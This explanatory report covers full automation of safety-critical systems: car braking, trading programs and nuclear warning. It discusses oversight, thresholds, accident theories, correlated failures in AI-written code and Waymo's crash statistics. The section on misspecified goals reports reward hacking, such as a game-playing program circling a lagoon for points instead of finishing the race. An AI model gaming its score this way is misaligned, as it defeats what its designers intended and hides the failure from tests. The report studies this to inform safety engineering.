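# Full Automation of Safety-Critical Systems: Evidence from Cars, Economies and Nuclear Deterrents

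## What full automation means and how its failures do harm

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or cause serious damage. Examples include car brakes, aircraft controls, the computers that trade on stock exchanges and the networks that warn governments of incoming missiles. Engineers have been automating parts of these systems for decades, often because people react too slowly for the task. Full automation is the end point of this process. The machine senses, decides and acts without needing a person's approval, and no one can intervene in time to stop it.

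The harm done by a machine's errors depends only partly on how often it errs. A car that brakes for a shadow and a warning network that reports a shadow as an attack make the same kind of mistake, but the possible consequences are very different.

### The control loop

Most automatic controllers repeat a cycle called a control loop. A sensor measures a quantity, a computer compares the measurement with a target, a motor or valve or brake adjusts the quantity, and the sensor measures it again. The return of the result to the sensor is called feedback.

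Automatic emergency braking is an everyday example. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, issued a rule that requires carmakers to fit it to all new cars and light trucks. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that the requirement will save at least 362 lives a year. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, though in March 2026 the transport department was preparing to propose giving them two more years, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a note by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

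The loop begins with sensors, typically a camera and a radar, which pick out an object ahead and measure its distance and speed. The computer divides the distance by the speed at which the gap is closing to get the time left before a collision. At 80 km/h, for example, a stationary car 47 metres ahead is about 2.1 seconds away. When the time runs short, a sound and a light warn the driver. The system brakes if the driver does nothing and adds force if the driver brakes too gently. The sensors keep measuring throughout, and each new reading can change the response.

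Feedback lets an automated system correct small errors before they do serious harm. If a car misjudges the gap to the vehicle ahead, it can adjust its braking when a better estimate arrives a fraction of a second later. Feedback helps only while the action can still be adjusted, and a ballistic missile launch cannot be adjusted once the missile has left its silo, even if later measurements show that the order to fire was a mistake.

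### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

The usual terms for the human role in such a loop have a long history in the debate on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains how the Pentagon uses them. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. The same terms apply outside warfare, where a person in the loop must approve before the system acts, and a person on the loop can stop a system that acts by itself.

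Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Nothing passes the gate until the person opens it, so the system stops if they fall asleep. A process with a switch keeps running until the person turns it off, even if they have fallen asleep.

A person on the loop can prevent harm only if they have time to notice a fault, understand it and act. If the machine can do the damage before then, the system is fully automated, regardless of how its manual describes it. Baum and Laux give emergency braking as an example of an action too fast for anyone to correct in the moment. The same car may keep its driver in the loop for lane changes, by requiring confirmation of each one, and on the loop for navigation, by letting the driver overrule its choice of route. Full automation is therefore a property of a particular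 function, not of a whole vehicle.

Whether a system is fully automated can also depend more on policy than on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis on a law and policy website, describes the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator on the loop, and the company's chief executive said in 2023 that in practice the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. An order could remove that step without any change to the drone. In cars, the change may be physical. Vimal (2026) reported in the trade publication *Just Auto* that NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for hand and foot brakes in vehicles built only for driverless use, which would leave an occupant with no brake to press.

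A human approver who has nothing to go on but the machine's own verdict adds much less than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. Suppose a warning computer reports an attack and an officer must confirm it within a minute, with no other sensor to consult. The officer cannot tell a true report from a false one. An officer who rejects one report in ten at random will stop a tenth of the false reports and a tenth of the true ones, which makes the system less likely to act but no more accurate. An officer who confirms every report changes nothing. To improve on the machine, the approver needs information that the machine lacks or has misread, and enough time to weigh it.

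The literature on oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) sets similar conditions. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to study it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens. Without these, their approval is little more than a formality. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, adds that the overseer must be fit for the task (neither exhausted nor drunk) and must want to do it properly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that a badly designed arrangement gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. These lists cannot show how often real supervisors fall short of the conditions, but their logic is hard to fault, and it counts against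 any safety claim that rests only on the presence of a person somewhere in the chain.

By setting limits beforehand, people can still influence machines that act too fast for review. Baum and Laux point out that someone who adjusts the sensitivity of emergency braking affects what the car will do later, even though nobody can intervene at the moment of danger. This control depends on how well people foresee the situations the machine will face, and the most important setting is usually the threshold at which it treats a signal as real.

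### False alarms, misses and the threshold

A detector can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of something that is not happening, and a miss is a failure to warn of something that is. Because sensors are imperfect, harmless and dangerous scenes sometimes look alike, so the designer has to set a threshold for how much evidence is enough to trigger a warning.

A hypothetical detector illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. It gives every scene a danger score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Harmless scenes average 0 and real hazards average 2, with each set of scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the detector raises a false alarm in 16 per cent of harmless scenes and misses 16 per cent of hazards. Lowering the threshold to 0 cuts misses to 2 per cent, but half of all harmless scenes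 then set off the alarm. Raising it to 2 cuts false alarms to 2 per cent, but the detector then misses half of all hazards. Reducing both errors together requires better evidence. If a better sensor raised the average hazard score to 4, a threshold of 2 would keep both errors at about 2 per cent.

Where the threshold should sit depends on what each error costs and on the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs at all, before any warning is considered. If *p* is the base rate, the standard rule for keeping expected losses low is to act only when

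(probability of this evidence if the danger is real) ÷ (probability of this evidence if it is not) > ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (harm from a false alarm ÷ harm from a miss).

If a danger is present in one scene in a thousand, and acting on a false alarm does as much harm as missing a real danger, a system should act only when its evidence is at least 999 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If a false alarm does only a tenth as much harm as a miss, a ratio of about 100 is enough. A surprise nuclear attack is very unlikely, and launching on a false alarm would be a catastrophe, so by this rule the evidence would have to be overwhelming. Anyone who favours launching on weaker evidence has to argue that a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm.

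Carmakers and their regulator have publicly disputed this trade-off. The 2024 braking rule requires cars to stop without touching the obstacle in a set of track tests at up to 100 km/h. A second document with the same title, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), responds to the industry's petitions against that requirement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, argued that cars with systems sensitive enough to pass would also brake for nonexistent obstacles and might be hit from behind. Toyota added that braking from higher speeds must begin earlier, before it is clear what the driver in front intends to do.

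NHTSA called these objections largely speculative because the petitioners had supplied no data on how much more often false braking would occur. But the agency conceded that it could not quantify false activations either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that they would be no more frequent than in existing cars. Its best answer was that estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, so they could still exceed the costs even if cars made many unnecessary stops. It also cited rapid technical progress. In one independent test at 70 km/h, the share of cars that avoided a stationary target on every run rose from 10 per cent in the 2023 model year to 56 per cent in 2024. This is good evidence that cars now miss fewer obstacles, but it does not settle the carmakers' point, because a test with a real target in the road cannot measure how often a car brakes for nothing.

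The rule includes two tests of whether a car brakes when it shouldn't. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, which some sensors have mistaken for obstacles. In the other, it passes between two stationary cars in the neighbouring lanes. The system may not add more than 0.25g of braking, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, in either test. NHTSA describes the tests as a minimum and far from comprehensive, and says that no regulator could test every circumstance in which a car might brake wrongly.

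### How far a failure reaches

Equally ordinary faults can cause a false alarm in a car and a false alarm in a missile warning system. The resulting harm is roughly the damage per action, times the number of actions each copy of the system takes before someone stops it, times the number of copies that share the fault, less whatever people can put right afterwards. The number of actions depends on how fast the system acts compared with how fast people can correct it. For a trading program, the numbers of actions and copies matter most, because each order may do little damage but there can be thousands of them. For a nuclear weapon, a single action does so much damage that the other terms hardly matter.

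The number of copies needs the most care because copies can share a fault, which undermines the usual defence against failure, a backup. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand uses, and fail independently, they fail together once in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, they fail together about once in ten thousand uses, a hundred times as often. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several components or copies at once. A second computer running the same software protects against a broken wire in the first, but hardly protects against a mistake in the program, because both computers have the same mistake.

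Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had a fault of this kind in 2026. It recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 instances in which one drove into a highway construction zone, ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported. The software could not recognise such zones or closed ramps on freeways, and every recalled car had the defect, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The recall covered almost the whole American fleet. Yet the cars met construction zones one by one, on different roads, so early incidents could alert engineers before most of the fleet had faced the same situation. Trading programs that all read the same falling price face it at the same time. Because the cars shared software, one correction could also serve them all.

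A final question about any automated system is whether it has a safe state, a condition it can fall back to without doing harm. The Pentagon's directive tries to build one into autonomous weapons. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's intended limits must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input.

| | Driverless car | Trading system | Nuclear deterrent |
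|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of one wrong action | Usually a few deaths or injuries at most | Usually a small loss, which repetition can make ruinous | Possibly millions of deaths, and more if the other side retaliates |
| Speed of action against correction | The car acts in a fraction of a second; engineers repair the fleet later | Orders leave in thousandths of a second; staff may need minutes to find the fault | Leaders have minutes to check a warning, and no correction follows a launch |
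| Copies that share the fault | Thousands of cars, which meet the trigger at different times | Many programs, which respond to the same prices at once | Few warning networks, but a single false report can put a whole arsenal on alert |
| Can anyone undo it? | Repairs and compensation, but no remedy for a death | In part: exchanges can cancel some trades | No |
| Safe state | Usually, stopped at the roadside | Usually, a halt in trading | Holding fire, if enough weapons would survive an attack |

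The safe states in the bottom row carry risks of their own. A car that stops in a fast lane is a hazard, which is why the regulator worries about false braking. A circuit breaker, which automatically halts trading when prices move too far too fast, leaves investors holding whatever they were trying to sell. The nuclear case is the hardest. Waiting does no harm if the warning is false, but if it is true and the weapons sit in silos that the enemy can destroy, a government that waits may lose them. Submarines at sea ease the dilemma because an attacker cannot easily find them, so a government can hold fire and still retaliate later. Whether a deterrent has a safe state therefore depends at least as much on how its owner has built and based its weapons as on the warning computer.

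The three fields also differ in the evidence they offer. Driverless cars have covered very many miles, and minor crashes are common enough for statisticians to calculate rates and compare them with those of human drivers. Markets have had only a handful of severe automated crashes, which are recorded in detail but are too few to give a dependable rate. Nuclear deterrents have had false alarms but no launch. People stood between the warning and the weapons in those incidents, so the absence of a launch is evidence about people and machines working together, and cannot show that a machine alone would have held fire. The alarms are more useful for judging what a machine alone would have done, because one can ask whether each signal would have satisfied an automatic launch rule.

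## Theories of why automated systems and their supervisors fail

A backup helps little if it shares a fault with the system it protects. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a backup can also cause an accident. He developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and in *Normal Accidents* (1984) he expanded it into a general theory of why some technologies fail however carefully people run them.

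### Normal accidents and high reliability

Perrow's theory attributes some accidents to two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly alters others, leaving no time for anyone to step in. Complexity makes faults slow to diagnose, and tight coupling removes the time needed to diagnose them. In a system with both properties, small faults that would be harmless on their own can combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a guide to Perrow's book, points out that by "normal" he meant inevitable, not frequent.

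Extra safeguards can make a system less safe because each one adds parts and interactions. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the disaster. Perrow concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident in them would be catastrophic.

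Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's diagnosis but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They argue that he treated redundancy as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also simplify a design, loosen its couplings, replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or fit interlocks that block a dangerous sequence of actions. They can limit the damage without a complete list of causes, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every way it might sink. This is a good answer to Perrow, but it has less force where speed is the whole purpose of the system. A network meant to fire missiles before the enemy's warheads land is tightly coupled by choice, and its owner could loosen it only by giving up that aim.

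Another group of researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. Their work became known as high reliability theory. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), its advice includes independent backup channels, authority for the people closest to a danger, continuous training and close study of near misses.

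Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations were poor tests. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, which leaves time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or divert the plane. Both operations are loosely coupled, so their good records are what Perrow would have expected. They also object to defining a high reliability organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not, because almost any hazardous business still operating would qualify.

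In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, examined a harder case, the American nuclear forces of the Cold War. They were complex and tightly coupled, but they also had the discipline, money, training and layers of backup that high reliability theorists recommend. They had never set off a weapon by accident, which seemed to support those theorists. Sagan therefore looked for near-accidents and found several that outsiders had not known about. His conference summary, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why such organisations can't be made completely safe. Redundant devices in a complex organisation often create hidden common-cause failures. Tight coupling spreads a failure quickly from one system to the next. Members' own interests restrict what the organisation learns from its mistakes.

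Near-accidents are ambiguous evidence, because an optimist can count each one as a success for the safeguard that stopped it. They support Perrow's theory more clearly when a safeguard caused the trouble, or when the organisation hid the event and so could not learn from it. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the military had done its task "with less success than we knew" but with more than anyone should have expected. The task was so hard, he explained, because political leaders wanted weapons that would always work when ordered, even after a devastating attack, and would never go off otherwise. They would accept neither misses nor false alarms, although reducing one tends to increase the other.

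### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the critics of Perrow discussed above, explains accidents in terms of control loops. She argues that an accident happens when a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits, which can occur even when every part works as specified.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, in 1999. Its software was meant to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the legs signalled touchdown, but unfolding the legs also produced false signals. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another case, a navy pilot following a test plan aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy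 missile. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile if something blocked the chosen one. An antenna was in the way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

A second sensor or computer of the same design would not have helped in either case, because the fault lay in what the designers had asked for. Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), therefore looks for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control loop and ask of each command when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

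- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- It gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances.
- It gives a safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops a command too soon or continues it for too long.

*Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) applies STPA to emergency braking in a car with no driver to take over. The analysis aims to prevent three kinds of accident: hitting something that can move, hitting something that cannot, and injuring the passengers without a collision, for instance by braking too violently. The command is the braking force, which ranges from zero to full. Each of the four possibilities can arise in such a car even when no component is broken.

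| Unsafe control action | Example in emergency braking | A cause that involves no broken part |
|---|---|---|
| Needed command missing | The car does not brake for a stationary lorry | The software classifies the lorry as an overhead sign |
| Unsafe command given | The car brakes hard for a steel plate while another vehicle follows closely | The plate reflects radar as strongly as a car does |
| Wrong timing | Braking starts half a second late | The software waits for several matching readings before it treats an object as real |
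| Wrong duration | The brakes stay on after the road has cleared | A delayed sensor reading still shows the obstacle |

A half-second delay in braking can determine whether a car crashes. At 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 0.7g needs about 36 metres to stop. If its sensors detect a lorry 47 metres ahead, it has 11 metres to spare, so it must start braking within half a second.

Analysts then turn each unsafe action into a rule that the controller must obey. For braking, the rule against missing an obstacle conflicts with the rule against stopping needlessly. STPA reveals this conflict early, when the design is easier to change, but designers still have to resolve it by choosing a threshold.

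Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. They developed and teach the method, so their claim warrants some caution, and a longer list of scenarios is better only if some of the added ones could really happen. But the Mars and missile cases show that looking only for broken parts would miss important causes.

### What automation leaves to the operator

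A human supervisor is also a controller, and can switch off a working system or wait too long to switch off a faulty one. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why good automation makes these mistakes hard to avoid. She argued that designers regard operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but the designers' own mistakes stay in the system. Designers also automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of the tasks that designers could not automate.

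The operator then loses the practice needed for those tasks. After months of watching a computer bring a chemical process to a new temperature, someone who used to do it smoothly may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Unused knowledge also fades. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

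Operators also lack a picture of what the process is doing. In manually run plants, some operators came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor who must take over within seconds has no time to do this. Constant watching doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

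Bainbridge's most serious objection is that human supervisors may be unable to check a computer's decisions adequately. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The supervisor therefore cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the engineers installed it because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to approve the result.

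Practice on simulators helps, and Bainbridge also suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. But simulators can't prepare operators for faults that nobody has anticipated. The systems that least often need human help may therefore need the most spending on training, even though their owners hope to save money on it. Bainbridge drew on studies of attention and of plant operators, but her paper is mainly an argument and gives no failure rates. Later experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, measured part of the problem.

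Removing the supervisor altogether would end the failures of attention and skill, but it would leave the designer's errors in place with nobody to catch them. Bainbridge wrote that failures that unfold within seconds, too fast for any operator, need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. Perrow agreed, but Bainbridge reached this conclusion from the limits of human attention.

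### Whether separate programs fail separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately to guard against designers' errors, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. As with duplicate sensors, this greatly improves reliability only if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, from which an earlier experiment had helped to remove ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the task with each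 other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities failed together, so a common teacher could not explain the shared failures. Several programmers had made the same subtle mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees.

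Knight and Leveson showed that nobody can simply assume that separately written programs fail independently and multiply their failure rates. They thought this was probably because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so people who never meet still make mistakes in the same places. They tested only one problem, with programs of no more than about a thousand lines, and did not claim that voting among programs was useless.

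Forty years later the same question arises for AI, because one AI system can write or check another's work at little cost. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, while 115 such cases would be expected if they failed independently. Most of the failing programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

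Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the technique is useful, and it is useful against rare errors peculiar to one program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed only 419 times. But voting can't remove an error that two of the three programs share. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, and the rest failed around 416 times each on average, which is almost exactly the number of failures caused by the shared mistake.

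Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same across 224 programming problems and 12 language models. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That figure fell to 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones, which is a problem for safety because a second opinion would be most valuable in unusual conditions.

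Different models also tend to make the same mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Part of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but that doesn't make the second model any more useful as a check. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three leading developers on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

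It is less clear whether better models make more independent mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if different companies had built them. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their sample had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both findings may be correct. Neither would justify assuming that two AI systems make independent mistakes just because they come from different suppliers.

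### Unfamiliar inputs and misspecified goals

Programmers write the rules of a conventional program, but a learned system, such as a neural network, gets its rules from examples or trial and error, which creates two further ways to fail.

The first theory is that automated systems fail on inputs unlike their training data. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples. Many different sets of numbers can match them equally well, just as many curves can pass through the same few points, but these sets may produce very different outputs on other inputs. For example, a braking controller trained only on dry roads might need 36 metres to stop from 80 km/h. On ice with a tenth of the grip, it would need 360 metres, but its training would not have penalised it for braking far too late on ice. Gaps in training data are one possible reason why Waymo's recalled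 robotaxis could not recognise construction zones on freeways.

A learned system may give no sign that an input is unlike the data it was trained on. A typical image classifier divides 100 per cent of its confidence among the categories it was trained to recognise. If those are cars, pedestrians, cyclists and empty road, a classifier shown an overturned trailer must still choose among the four, and it may put 95 per cent on empty road. Designers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but the detector also needs a threshold and will produce its own false alarms and misses. The problem is acute for nuclear warning because no country has ever recorded a real missile attack with nuclear weapons. A learned warning system would have to train on test launches and simulations, and its builders could not check how closely these resemble a real attack.

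The second failure can occur in familiar conditions. A system trained by trial and error, a technique called reinforcement learning, receives a numerical score and learns whatever behaviour raises it. If the score leaves out something that matters, the system may score very well while failing to do what its designers intended. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

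The same thing can happen to an automatic braking system. Suppose its designers penalize it 1,000 points for hitting an obstacle and 1 point for an unnecessary stop. To minimize its expected penalty, it should brake whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 0.1 per cent. But suppose one unnecessary stop in a hundred also causes an equally bad rear-end crash, which the designers forgot to count. The penalty for an unnecessary stop should then be 11 points, and the car should brake only when the chance of a collision exceeds about 1.1 per cent. The trained system's threshold for braking will be about a tenth of what it should be, and no test that uses the designers' scoring will detect the error.

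*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends Leveson's method to a braking controller trained by reinforcement learning. The four types of unsafe action remain the same, but analysts must look for their causes in the training data and scoring as well as in the sensors and code. A human supervisor, or a second model trained on the same examples, helps only by detecting what the training left out.

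### From failure paths to failure rates

Knowing how a system could fail is enough to start improving it. Deciding whether to use it also requires some idea of how often it will fail, which the theories do little to provide. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable would hold whether one happened every ten years or every ten thousand. Leveson and Thomas state that analysts using STPA consider the worst case, not how likely it is. This is sensible for a designer, who wants to remove every dangerous command, but it gives a government no basis for comparing a machine with the people it would replace.

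Engineers have traditionally calculated such rates by combining the failure rates of the parts. The result is only as accurate as the assumptions behind it. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. Their maker had estimated that a cell would vent hot gas once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

Testing the finished system avoids those assumptions but takes too long when the target is very demanding. Critical aircraft systems are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours of operation without such a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single copy. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical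 testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Adding a second, separately written program does not shorten the testing, because the two failure rates can be multiplied only if the programs fail independently, and proving that at such low rates would take just as long.

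## Crash statistics from driverless cars

The figure of three billion hours comes from a short calculation of how much one can conclude from a run without failures. The same calculation gives the distance a driverless car must cover before one can conclude anything about deaths from its record.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system has the same small probability *p* of failing on every trial, and no trial affects another. The probability that it completes *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

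(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) almost equals −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, if a system completes 300 trials without a failure, for example, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 100 trials. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials alone can't show that.

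*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is a trial, driverless cars would need to cover about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 test cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

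The requirement is lowest when there are no deaths. By the same method, a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated would take their hundred cars 400 years. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, called the 400 years silly, because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14. He is right that the time depends on the size of the fleet. But Kalra and Paddock had raised the problem of getting the evidence before deployment, when a company does not yet have 100,000 cars on the road.

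Lorenzo Strigini, the researcher Jones was answering, defended their conclusion but pointed out that it assumes neither the car nor its surroundings change. Strictly, the count starts again with every software update or new city. In practice, engineers have other reasons to trust a car before it drives its first mile. Strigini and his colleagues calculate how much a clean record should add to that trust, and find that it depends heavily on how much trust was justified to begin with.

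Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is reasonable, even though testing cannot confirm it. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that the test would take even longer than three billion hours, because they allow one failure in a billion ten-hour flights and wait for the first failure. That would take one unit 1.14 million years on average, and 10,000 units 114 years.

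Correcting faults as they appear doesn't shorten the test enough to help. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in one program's failure rate as programmers removed its bugs, and calculated that finding the last bug that mattered would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

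Cars face a much looser standard than aircraft. At an average speed of 25 miles an hour, the American road death rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, which is about 270 times the failure rate allowed for a single critical aircraft system. Injuries are more common than deaths, so researchers can compare a fleet's injury rate with that of human drivers after a few million miles.

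### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That rate is 82 per cent lower, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes over that distance. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

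The figures for human drivers come from state police records and traffic counts. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because, according to NHTSA, 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

Waymo's most recent comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction in that comparison was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The same is true in the newer data, with 15 such injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. A later Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, also adjusted for the hours at which the cars drive.

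The best check from outside the company is *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Waymo must report far more trivial bumps than human drivers do, so the researchers read the written account of every crash that companies reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and assessed whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged that 22 per cent met that test or might have. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, in about 50 million miles.

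| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | about 79–85% |
| | | Serious injury or death | 95% | about 85–99% |
| Scanlon and colleagues, to September 2025 | 127 million | Any injury | 82% | 77–88% |
| | | Serious injury or death | 90% | 78–100% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Any the police would hear of | 68% | 60–75% |
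| | | Any injury | 81% | 68–89% |

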